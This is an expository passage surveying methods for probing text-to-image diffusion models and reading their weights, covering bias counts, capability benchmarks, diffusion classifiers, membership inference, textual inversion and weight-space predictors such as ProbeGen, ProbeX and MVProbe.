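Each probing result covers only the inputs somebody tried. The methods people call probing also differ widely in the access they need. Some work through any website that returns pictures, while others need the weights on the investigator's own computer.

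### Prompting many times and counting

The simplest method is to send the same prompt many times and count what appears in the images. The counts estimate how often the generator draws a particular feature when the prompt doesn't specify it.

Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass probed Stable Diffusion for Bloomberg in *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). They generated 300 pictures for each of 14 occupations and three terms related to crime, 5,100 in total, and recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown. Only about 3% of the pictures of judges showed women, although women make up about 34% of judges in the United States.

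With 300 pictures, random starting noise cannot explain a gap that wide. The count doesn't identify the cause, though, which could lie in the training pictures, their captions or the text encoder. It also doesn't show that the model can't draw a female judge, since the prompt never asked for one. Nick Kolkin, an engineer quoted by Adobe Research (2025), says of a similar bias towards male doctors that the models were trained on diverse pictures, but in the wrong proportions.

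A count of a commercial product's outputs may not describe the model's weights at all. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that it had begun adjusting DALL-E 2 at the system level to produce more diverse pictures when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. An auditor who counted before and after the announcement could have found a large change without learning anything about the weights.

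### Testing counting, position and spelling

A capability test uses prompts that have a right answer. The prompts in GenEval, a widely used set, describe, for example, a certain number of objects or one object to the left of another. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, generated four pictures for each GenEval prompt with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Three people checked each picture, which counted as correct only if all three approved it.

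| What the prompt asks for | Pictures per model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 320 | 84.7% | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| Two objects | 396 | 26.5% | 32.6% | 77.3% |
| An object in a given colour | 376 | 58.2% | 69.9% | 83.5% |
| Two objects, each in its own colour | 400 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 63.0% |
| A given number of objects | 320 | 30.6% | 34.7% | 71.9% |
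| Two objects in a given position | 400 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The position scores look worse when compared with chance. The prompts use four relations: left of, right of, above and below. A model that drew both objects but did not use these words would be right about a quarter of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew two objects in 26.5% of pictures, so it could have scored about 7% for position by chance, but it scored 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different prompts, but it gives no sign that this version used the position words at all.

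These models came out between 2022 and 2024, so the scores don't describe the leading generators of late 2026. Spelling shows how quickly such results go out of date. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a 2022 post by Swimmer963 based on dozens of hours of experiments, reports that the only word the generator could spell consistently was "STOP", and only on a stop sign. Four years later, The Decoder described Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 as able to render readable text ten pixels high.

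The same post shows that a failed test doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault. One commenter noted that the first DALL-E had been better at spelling than DALL-E 2, and suspected that the cause was the new way DALL-E 2 passed the prompt to its image generator. Google soon announced Imagen, a generator with a much larger text encoder, and its sample pictures contained legible words. This fits the commenter's suspicion, but Imagen also differed from DALL-E 2 in other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI could examine DALL-E 2's internals to check.

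Well-chosen prompts can still test a specific idea about how a generator works. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested whether DALL-E 2 gives each word in a prompt a single role, as people do when they read. When a prompt contained a noun with two meanings, such as "bat", the generator sometimes drew both in the same picture. A word could also appear as one object and change the properties of another. These results let them reject the idea that each word has one role, without access to the model's weights.

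### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

Daras and Dimakis (2022) made the most surprising claim based on output-only access, in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. They asked DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The subtitles were gibberish, as the model's text usually was, but typing pieces of them back in as prompts produced consistent pictures. "Vicootes" gave vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds.

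Another nonsense phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", seemed to stand for bugs or pests. When Daras and Dimakis put "eating" between the phrase for birds and the phrase for bugs, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They concluded that the generator seemed to have developed its own vocabulary.

The evidence that these phrases form a "vocabulary" is fairly weak. The phrase for bugs produced bugs or pests only about half the time, and mostly other animals the rest of the time. In some artistic styles, the phrase for birds produced flying insects. Daras and Dimakis say that reliable phrases are hard to find and that they tried many pieces of text, but they don't report how many failed. Because a generator produces an image for any text, anyone who tries enough gibberish will find some that gives similar pictures several times in a row.

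There are also simpler explanations. Text encoders split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, and those pieces occur in real words. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Raphaël Millière built nonsense words by joining parts of words from several languages. "Falaiscoglieklippantilado", made from the French, Italian, German and Spanish words for "cliff", produced images of cliffs. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks rather like the Latin name of a species, which may be enough to suggest an animal.

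Daras and Dimakis themselves suspect that their phrases are adversarial examples, meaning inputs that happen to fool a network. If so, the text encoder turns the nonsense into vectors close to those for "bird", and the rest of the generator works as usual. DALL-E 2's users could not check this because they did not get the text encoder's output.

I think some meaningless strings did produce images of birds much more often than expected by chance. This doesn't show that the generator had a language, but it matters for safety because a filter that blocks forbidden words would let such strings through.

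### How many pictures it takes to imitate someone

Outputs reveal more when the investigator can also search the training data. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) asked how many training pictures of a person or an artist's work a model needs before it can imitate either recognisably, a number they call the imitation threshold. Imitation is broader than memorisation because the new picture only has to be recognisable as that person or style, not match a training picture.

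The ideal experiment would train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 available pictures. Instead, they took existing models and compared people who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies. For celebrities, the method works like this:

1. Choose 400 celebrities, some with no training pictures and some with hundreds of thousands. Find the captions that contain each name, and use a face-recognition network to estimate how many of the pictures really show that person. On average, only 60% do.
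2. Generate 1,000 pictures of each celebrity, using five prompts and 200 draws of starting noise for each. The face-recognition network scores how closely the generated faces resemble the most similar training pictures.
3. Sort the celebrities by their number of training pictures and use a statistical algorithm to find the first point where the average score jumps.

They repeated this for politicians and for classical and modern artists. The thresholds ranged from 208 pictures, for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1, to 626, for celebrities in an earlier model from the same family. In Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold for celebrities was 399.

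That figure is probably less precise than the reported 399 ± 3 suggests. The 3 is a standard error, obtained by recalculating the threshold 1,000 times on random subsets of the celebrities. A graph in the same paper gives the threshold as 399 ± 85, and 85 divided by the square root of 1,000 is about 3. So 85 is probably the spread between individual recalculations, and a different set of celebrities could easily have given 320 or 480.

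Other checks support the method. When Verma and colleagues trained models on new concepts with different numbers of pictures, the thresholds differed from their estimates by at most 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.85. In 82.5% of cases, the threshold correctly predicted whether people would see a resemblance.

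The exceptions show that a picture count can easily be misleading. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name, but the model imitated her well. She had another 12,177 as "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same representation. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her poorly.

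I think Verma and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a model cannot reproduce a concept that appears in fewer training pictures than the threshold, and that courts could use this in copyright cases. The threshold marks where the average for a group jumps, so it doesn't establish whether the model can imitate a particular artist. Their prompts also identified people only by name, and a model might be able to draw a person's face even if the name alone doesn't produce it.

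### Using noise predictions to label pictures

The next method requires running the denoising network on its own, not just looking at finished pictures. An investigator adds known noise to a real photograph and checks how well the network predicts that noise with different prompts.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a way of labelling pictures, called the diffusion classifier. It chooses the label whose prompt gives the lowest average error:

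$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i},\,t_i,\,c)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $c$ runs over the candidate prompts, $\epsilon_i$ is one of $N$ draws of noise, and $x_{t_i}$ is the photograph with that noise added at the strength for step $t_i$. This is the same error that training reduced. A caption that fits the photograph helps the network separate it from the noise, so the right label should give a smaller error than a wrong one. The average error serves as a proxy for the probability of the photograph given the prompt, with a lower error indicating a higher probability. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the photograph most probable is also the most probable label given the photograph.

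Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the two candidates are "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". These numbers are invented:

| Noise draw | Error with "cat" | Error with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| Second | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| Third | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.134 |

The classifier picks "cat" because 0.131 is less than 0.134. The errors differ much less between labels than between noise draws, so the classifier must test both labels with the same draws. Someone who tried "cat" only with the second draw and "dog" only with the third would compare 0.187 with 0.098 and choose "dog". Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real errors.

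They tested the method with Stable Diffusion 2.0 on eight sets of photographs. For comparison, they trained one ordinary classifier on pictures the generator produced for each label, and another on the generator's activations for labelled photographs. They also tested OpenCLIP, a strong model for matching pictures to text. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each method labelled correctly.

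| Photographs | Trained on generated pictures | Trained on activations | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 12.6 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 35.3 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 97.3 |
| Aircraft | 9.4 | 35.2 | 26.4 | 42.3 |
| Pets | 31.3 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 94.6 |
| Flowers | 22.1 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 79.9 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 38.0 | 87.2 | 95.4 | 98.3 |
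| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 18.9 | 56.6 | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 5.2 | 10.2 | 43.4 | 69.2 |

This is some of the best evidence for probing. On six of the eight sets, the diffusion classifier's noise predictions gave better labels than the activations did, even though only the activation method learned from labelled examples. However, Li and colleagues used activations from only one layer at one noise level, and using more of them might have given better results.

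The method is slow. Labelling one photograph of a pet took 18 seconds on a single graphics card, even though the program dropped unlikely breeds early. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, one photograph took about 1,000 seconds.

Li and colleagues also reported that the diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at telling apart captions with the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". It scored 38.5%, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP, 25% for chance and 89.5% for people. Jeong and colleagues later tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks of this general kind. CLIP-type models usually did better, except on the positions of objects.

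In those tests, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was by far the best of the three at drawing but averaged only 39% at recognition, compared with 43% for the earlier versions. One reason was the style of the photographs. Each version was good at recognising pictures it had drawn itself, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium lost the most accuracy on pictures from the other two. Another reason was the choice of noise levels. When Jeong and colleagues used a small part of the test data to learn which noise levels to emphasise, the model's score on one task rose from 63% to 98%. A low score from a diffusion classifier may therefore result from averaging over the wrong noise levels.

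A high score can also be misleading. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when they changed only a picture's background. The rule adds up errors across the whole picture, so larger areas have more influence on the result. The classifier often accepted a caption that was wrong about a small object but right about a much larger one.

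Fathi and colleagues also tested whether the classifier matches colours to the right objects. Given a picture of a strawberry and a banana, for example, it had to choose between prompts such as "a red strawberry and another object" and "a yellow strawberry and another object". With fruit in natural colours, it chose the right colour 21% of the time and the other fruit's colour 64% of the time. With artificial pictures of fruit in unusual colours, it chose the right colour 62% of the time.

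The proposed explanation is that the word "strawberry" already implies red, so the colour word has more effect on the other fruit. Maps of where the errors occurred support this. The classifier's answer shows that the model associates a prompt with a picture, but the reason may not be the one an investigator assumes.

### Asking whether a picture was in the training set

The same error can be used for membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a particular picture was in the training set. Training reduces the error on the training pictures, so a picture with an unusually low error may have been one of them. The simplest rule is to choose a cut-off and classify every picture with an error below it as a training picture.

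A low error doesn't prove that a model was trained on a picture, because a simple picture, such as a mug on a white background, gives a low error either way. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues addressed this by training several copies of a small model on different halves of a dataset. This showed them what error to expect for each picture with and without training on it. The method worked well, but nobody outside a large company can retrain a commercial generator several times.

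Later researchers found that many tests had made the method look better than it was. If the training pictures come from one collection and the others from a different one, a method can succeed by telling the collections apart. For *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), Jan Dubiński and colleagues assembled two groups of similar pictures, one from Stable Diffusion's training data and one from outside it. Existing methods did poorly at distinguishing the two groups.

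Chumeng Liang and Jiaxuan You reached the same conclusion for several large generators in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024).

Large models are harder to test, probably because their training uses each picture so rarely. The first Stable Diffusion trained for 431,000 steps on about 880 million pictures, counting repeats, from a collection of 2.3 billion. Many pictures in the collection therefore can't have been used even once, and most of the others were unlikely to leave a detectable trace.

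A low error is therefore weak evidence that a company trained on a certain picture, and an ordinary error is weak evidence that it did not. A near-exact copy from the generator would be much stronger evidence, but generators never reproduce most of their training pictures that closely.

### Searching for a word that draws an object

Swimmer963 could not get DALL-E 2 to draw an Otto bicycle, a Victorian design with two large wheels side by side. The generator may have been unable to draw one, or it may have been able to but needed a prompt other than "Otto bicycle". Prompts alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but gradient access can help.

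Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). The investigator supplies three to five photographs of an object and invents a word for it, usually written S\*. The text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each word, and S\* gets a new vector $v$ that the investigator can adjust. The search looks for

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,c(v))\big\rVert^2$$

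where $x_0$ is one of the photographs and $c(v)$ is the text embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of S\*". This is the training procedure again, except that the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. Afterwards, a user can type "S\* on the moon" and get a new picture of the object.

In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, $v$ has 768 numbers, while a single photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. The vector is too small to hold the photographs, so most of what appears in the new pictures must come from the weights. If the search found a vector that gave good Otto bicycles, the model must already have been able to draw one and lacked only the link between the name and the bicycle.

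That doesn't mean the training data included one. Textual inversion also works for a toy or sculpture that somebody made last week, because the model can combine shapes and materials it learned from other objects. For the same reason, the imitation threshold can't guarantee privacy. A model that cannot draw a woman from her name may still draw a fair likeness once someone has used a few photographs of her to find a vector.

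### Mapping the pictures behind one prompt

Each of these methods requires the investigator to choose what to look for. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues wanted to know what a generator varies when nobody specifies what to vary. According to Adobe Research, they began with features a person would think of when drawing a dog, such as eyes and ears. This didn't work well. The pictures differed more in whether the dog looked like a golden retriever or a pit bull, so the team decided to derive the categories from the pictures.

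SliderSpace (2025) generates many pictures from one prompt, such as "a dog", and uses CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these lists vary. SliderSpace trains a small LoRA adapter for each direction, which pushes new pictures that way. The user gets a slider for each adapter, and one might make the dog more like a retriever.

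The sliders can also bring out variety that the generator rarely produces. Developers often simplify a model to make it faster, and the simplified model tends to favour common results, such as golden retrievers for "dog". Gandikota hopes to build "an atlas of what a diffusion model knows".

Such an atlas would depend partly on CLIP. If CLIP gives nearly the same numbers to two kinds of dog, SliderSpace won't find the difference between them. SliderSpace also covers only one prompt at a time, and only the variations that appeared in the sample.

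### How much of this needs the weights file

People often call a method "black-box" if it doesn't require interpreting the weights. Almost all the methods above fit that definition, but many of them can't be used on a closed product.

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Counting, capability tests, search for a hidden vocabulary | Finished pictures |
| Imitation threshold | Finished pictures and searchable training data |
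| Diffusion classifier, membership inference from errors | Noise predictions for chosen pictures, noise and prompts |
| Textual inversion | Gradients |
| SliderSpace | Gradients and the ability to add weights |

Only the methods in the first row work on a typical commercial generator. Anyone can collect pictures and analyse them with CLIP, as SliderSpace does, but training its sliders requires the weights.

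Some of these limits come from what companies choose to offer. If a company returned noise predictions, outsiders could run the diffusion classifier without its weights. If it also accepted invented word vectors, they could imitate a gradient search by changing one number at a time and measuring how the error changes. With 768 numbers, each step would take 769 measurements, so a search of 5,000 steps would take almost four million, which is possible in principle but far too many for most auditors.

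Access to a model's noise predictions, rather than just its finished pictures, makes a large difference. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues got 61.4% of labels right using Stable Diffusion's noise predictions, but only 18.9% using a classifier trained on its finished pictures. Part of that gap may exist because the second classifier probably learned quirks of generated pictures that real photographs lack. Li and colleagues expected Imagen to do better than Stable Diffusion because of its stronger text encoder, but they couldn't test this because Google had not released the weights.

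## Learned test inputs compared with reading weights directly

Researchers can compare reading with probing fairly by giving both methods the same trained networks and the same question. They do this in weight-space learning, where they train one network, the predictor, to predict facts about other networks. The predictor learns from networks for which the answer is already known, such as what their training pictures showed or how accurate they are. Researchers then score it on networks it wasn't trained on. Some predictors take the weights as input, and others take the networks' responses to a set of test inputs.

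In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) compare reading a network's weights to static analysis of unknown software, which examines a program's code without running it. They compare probing the network with learned inputs to dynamic analysis, which runs the program and studies what it does. Dynamic analysis often works better for software, and they expected probing to work better for neural networks.

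A predictor that takes weights is at a disadvantage because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weight file but not what the network computes. If the predictor learns that accurate networks tend to have a large number in position 5,000, it will fail on a copy that lists the same units in another order. An older method, StatNN, avoids this by describing each layer with seven statistics, such as the mean and variance of its weights. These don't depend on the order, but they don't record which units are connected. Neural Graphs keeps that information by treating the network as a diagram of connected units, but it needs much more computation. A predictor that uses responses doesn't have this problem, since every network in the collection takes its inputs and returns its outputs in the same order.

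### Learning which inputs to use

The basic probing method has four steps:

1. Choose $k$ starting inputs, $p_1$ to $p_k$.
2. Run every network $f$ in the collection on all of them and record the outputs.
3. Let a classifier $C$ predict the fact $y$ from the list of outputs:

$$\hat y=C\big(f(p_1),\,f(p_2),\,\dots,\,f(p_k)\big)$$

4. Compare the prediction $\hat y$ with the known answer, adjust both the classifier and the inputs to reduce the error, and repeat from step 2.

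Learning the test inputs requires gradient access to the networks in the collection. After that, the method needs only a model's outputs, so it can also assess a closed model that accepts those inputs.

Kahana and colleagues tested this on four collections of networks. In two of them, each network is tiny and stores a single picture by returning the brightness at a given location. The predictor has to recognise which digit (MNIST) or type of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) the picture shows. The other two, CIFAR10-GS and CIFAR10 Wild Park, contain thousands of small image classifiers, which the predictor has to rank by accuracy. The ranking score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

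| Method | Test inputs | MNIST (share correct) | Fashion-MNIST (share correct) | CIFAR10-GS (τ) | Wild Park (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0 | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, weights only | 0 | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs, weights and responses | 128 | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Basic probing | 128 | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 128 | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

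Basic probing did at least as well as both methods that used only weights, although on CIFAR10-GS the difference from Neural Graphs was negligible. However, the learned inputs were no better than random ones. On Fashion-MNIST, 128 random locations scored 0.856, compared with 0.808 for the learned locations. Kahana and colleagues suspected that the learned inputs had overfitted, meaning they suited the networks in the training collection too closely.

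ProbeGen, an improved method, produces every input from a short code $z_i$ with one shared generator, $p_i=G(z_i)$. The generator has only linear layers, which limits how closely the inputs can adapt to particular networks. With 32 inputs, ProbeGen scored 0.844 on Fashion-MNIST, higher than basic probing scored with 128. On the digits, it needed only 0.02 billion arithmetic operations, while Neural Graphs needed 63.4 billion.

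These tests favour probing in some ways. Running a network that stores a picture returns the picture's pixels, so ProbeGen only has to recognise a digit from a sample of them. A method that reads the weights must first work out what the picture is. In the ranking tests, accurate classifiers tend to give more confident answers. A predictor given only the uncertainty of each answer still scored 0.877 on Wild Park, well above Neural Graphs with weights alone. Probing can therefore predict a network's accuracy from its confidence without revealing what the network has learned.

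More recent comparisons are less one-sided, and some newer weight readers beat ProbeGen in the published scores that Sarangi and colleagues list. For classifiers of house numbers, the best weight reader scored 0.931 and ProbeGen scored 0.873. For transformers trained on news articles, the scores were 0.914 and 0.885. The best results so far come from Sarangi and colleagues' own method, HiddenProbe, which runs the networks on learned inputs and records the activations in every layer as well as the outputs. It scored 0.957 and 0.916 on these two tests and came first on ten of the eleven tests they report.

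These networks are all far smaller than an image generator. To learn its inputs, ProbeGen must compute gradients through many networks at once, which takes about as much computing power as training them. Kahana and colleagues say that extending the method to Stable Diffusion would not be simple.

### Sending vectors through one weight matrix

ProbeX gets around this cost by using a single weight matrix instead of the whole network. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, multiply the matrix $X$ by a set of learned vectors $u_l$, encode each result, add up the encodings and make a prediction from the sum:

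$$e=\sum_{l}\mathcal{E}_l(Xu_l),\qquad \hat y=\mathcal{T}(e)$$

Each encoder $\mathcal{E}_l$ shortens the result with a matrix that all the encoders share, sets negative values to zero, and then applies its own small matrix. $\mathcal{T}$ turns the sum $e$ into the prediction. Training adjusts the vectors, the encoders and $\mathcal{T}$ together.

Horwitz and colleagues call this probing, but it needs the weights file, so this comparison counts it as reading. It doesn't give the generator a prompt or noise, or produce a picture. The vectors are a compact way to summarise the matrix. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a version with linear encoders and enough vectors can make exactly the same predictions as a linear classifier that takes every number in the matrix.

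The neurons in a hidden layer can still be in a different order in each model, so ProbeX works best on models that descend from the same original, a group Horwitz and colleagues call a Model Tree. They measured the effect of shared ancestry with two sets of 500 small image classifiers. Each classifier learned 25 of 50 possible categories, and they trained a linear predictor to identify those 25 from the weights. When every classifier started from different random weights, the predictor was right 50.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they all started from one network that had been through its training data once, it was right 84.4% of the time. Adding classifiers from other trees to the predictor's training set made it less accurate.

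Many public models do share an ancestor. Among about 250,000 models on Hugging Face whose origin was known, 20 trees covered half.

Horwitz and colleagues made 10,000 versions of Stable Diffusion by training LoRA adapters, each on five to ten photographs from one ImageNet category. They then trained ProbeX to turn an adapter's weights into a vector close to CLIP's text embedding of the category's name. This let them compare an adapter with any category name, even one missing from ProbeX's training set.

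The easier set, SD-200, had 25 adapters for each of 200 categories, mostly animal breeds. ProbeX picked the right category for 97.3% of new adapters from categories it had trained on. For 30 categories not used in its training, it was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. This is good evidence that a program can read something about a picture's subject from weights without generating a picture.

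The harder set, SD-1k, had 1,000 categories with only five adapters each. ProbeX identified 29.6% of adapters from familiar categories, fewer than the 38.2% that a linear classifier identified using the whole matrix. ProbeX identified 50.5% of adapters from unfamiliar categories, but it had only 150 names to choose from there.

### What the vectors miss

Probing is difficult partly because different matrices can give the same response. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (2, 2) both turn the vector (1, 1) into (4, 4), so a predictor given only this response cannot distinguish them. Heo and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever there are fewer test vectors than matrix columns.

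Their remedy, MVProbe, also sends responses back through the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, this turns (4, 4) into (16, 16) for one matrix and (24, 8) for the other. MVProbe combines four views of a matrix:

$$Xu,\qquad X^{T}v,\qquad XX^{T}w,\qquad X^{T}Xz$$

The vectors $u$, $v$, $w$ and $z$ are all learned. The last two views depend on how similar the matrix's rows or columns are to one another, which a single multiplication doesn't show directly.

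On SD-1k, Heo and colleagues got 35.8% with ProbeX and 97.9% with MVProbe for familiar categories, and 52.4% and 98.0% for unfamiliar ones. The weights therefore contained the information, and ProbeX scored low because of how it read them.

The extra views may not be the main reason for such gains. On a collection of ResNet image classifiers, ProbeX scored 81.6% and MVProbe 92.2%, but a version of MVProbe with only the original view, $Xu$, scored 90.4%. Most of the improvement there came from other parts of the design, such as rescaling each set of responses to a common range.

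### Measuring the change from a starting point

If all the models in a tree start from the same weights, they differ only in how far training has moved them. Suppose one weight is 0.730 in the original, 0.731 in one copy and 0.734 in another. The two copies look almost the same, but the second has moved four times as far. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, therefore subtract the original's matrix before applying the vectors:

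$$\Delta=X-X_{\text{original}}$$

They kept MVProbe's four views and changed only the inputs, by subtracting what the models share. For ResNet classifiers, this raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8%. Subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size gave 91.2%, so the benefit comes from removing the shared part. The gain was smaller in two other families of classifier and absent in a fourth, DINO, where accuracy stayed at 77.9%.

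Shin and colleagues also let training adjust the matrix to subtract, starting from the average of the models in the tree. This did better in all four families, with accuracies of 97.3% for ResNet and 79.1% for DINO, and it works even if the original model is unavailable. However, it requires knowing which models belong together. When they replaced 10% of a tree's training models with models from other trees, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

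A LoRA adapter already stores changes to the original weights, so subtracting Stable Diffusion's own matrix has no benefit. The adjustable version still raised accuracy on SD-1k from 98.0% to 99.0% for familiar categories and from 97.1% to 98.5% for unfamiliar ones.

These scores describe what fine-tuning added to a generator. The method cannot show what Stable Diffusion had learned before fine-tuning, because the subtraction removes that information.

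### Why a finite number of inputs can be enough

It might seem that two networks could always agree on every test input and still differ elsewhere. In September 2026, Sarangi and colleagues proved that this is impossible for many kinds of network if there are enough inputs. For a network design with $q$ weights, they showed that almost any choice of $2q+1$ inputs has this property for every pair of weight settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

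$$f(p_j,\theta_1)=f(p_j,\theta_2)\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,2q+1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(x,\theta_1)=f(x,\theta_2)\ \text{ for all } x$$

"Almost any" means that inputs drawn at random work with probability 1. The theorem assumes that both networks have the same known architecture, that the investigator sees the outputs exactly, and that the function is analytic. An analytic function is so smooth that its behaviour on any small stretch determines it everywhere. Networks built from tanh, sigmoid, sine or SiLU units are analytic, but ReLU networks aren't.

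The number $2q+1$ comes from counting degrees of freedom. Describing a pair of networks takes $2q$ numbers. Requiring the pair to agree on one input adds one equation, which normally removes one degree of freedom. After $2q$ inputs, only isolated pairs of different functions still agree, and one more input rules them out.

The smallest case is a network with one weight, $f(x,\theta)=\sin(\theta x)$, for which the theorem requires three inputs. Take two versions with weights of about 0.19 and 6.47:

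| Input | Output with weight 0.19 | Output with weight 6.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| √2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| √3 | 0.32 | −0.98 |

Many pairs of weights produce the same output on the first input, and a few, including this pair, also do so on the second. No two different weights produce the same output on all three inputs.

Sarangi and colleagues make the counting rigorous with the finite witness theorem from *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023). The theorem gives conditions under which a finite number of randomly chosen equations can replace an infinite family.

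No finite number of test inputs can rule out every difference between two ReLU networks. Three ReLU units can produce an output that is zero everywhere except for a triangular bump, which can be made narrow enough to fit between any two neighbouring test inputs. An analytic function cannot form such a bump, because it cannot be exactly zero along a stretch and then rise. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker result for ReLU networks: with enough random inputs, any network of the same design that gives the same answers on them very probably has outputs close to the original's on average.

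### What the theorem leaves open

Stable Diffusion's denoising network has about 860 million weights, so even if it meets the theorem's assumptions, the guarantee would require about 1.7 billion inputs. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that their number is far larger than researchers use in practice. They show that fewer inputs are enough if the investigator also records the activations in every layer, though anyone who can do that usually has the weights already. For a plain stack of layers with suitable units, one more input than the number of units in the widest layer is almost always enough, because the activations on either side of a layer give linear equations for its weights.

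Small errors in the outputs can also ruin the result. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, studied networks of tanh units, leaving out degenerate cases such as two identical units in one layer. Suppose each measured output is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the investigator finds a network that matches the measurements to within $\eta$. Then the error of that network on any input in the region studied is at most

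$$\frac{\varepsilon+\eta}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ depends on the test inputs and on the range of networks under consideration. The trouble is that $\delta$ can be tiny. If it is 0.0001, errors that add up to 0.001 in the measurements allow an error of 10 elsewhere. Grohs and Trödler also describe their earlier work on outputs that have been rounded, as the colours in an ordinary picture file are. In the worst case, accuracy then improves only slowly with more inputs, up to a number of inputs that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

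The theorem also does not provide a practical way to find the matching network. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard search methods succeed if they start close enough to the right weights, but someone investigating an unfamiliar generator has no such starting point.

The theorem doesn't specify which inputs to choose when someone can run only 10,000 instead of 1.7 billion. It also doesn't show how to interpret the generator's answers. A complete set of noise predictions would determine everything the generator can draw, as the weights file does, but neither shows which numbers relate to a concept such as "lighthouse". Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for any continuous property of the generator, some network could compute it from the answers, but training that network would require many generators for which the property is already known.

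### The need for a labelled collection

Every predictor in this comparison, whether it uses weights or responses, needs a labelled collection of models. Researchers can produce thousands of tiny networks or LoRA adapters, but no one will train thousands of full-size generators from scratch for this purpose. ProbeX needs further training for each new Model Tree, so an investigator with an unfamiliar generator would first have to make or collect many adapted copies of it.

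The labels also limit the questions a predictor can answer. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 8,192 of the 64,974 adapters behind weights2weights, the method for editing a person's features through the weights. The adapters have labels for 40 attributes, but no adapter is labelled as wearing a hat, so a predictor could not learn from them how wearing a hat affects the weights. The full collection also contains only 9,256 different people. If researchers divide it at random, adapters for the same person can be in both the training set and the test set, and a predictor may then score well just by recognising people from the training set.

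For a single adapter, generating a few pictures and looking at them is usually easier than reading the weights. Reading weights is more useful for searching public repositories, which hold hundreds of thousands of adapters. A program that needs only one matrix from each adapter can compare them all with a typed description without generating any pictures.

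## Whether learned content sits in identifiable places

ProbeX and MVProbe can identify an adapter's subject from its weights, but they don't show which weights hold it. If every style, object or memorised photograph had its own place in the weights, an investigator could check one place to find out whether a generator had memorised a photograph, and a developer could delete the photograph without affecting anything else. Several papers from 2023 and 2024 seemed to find such places.

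### Tracing a style through the network

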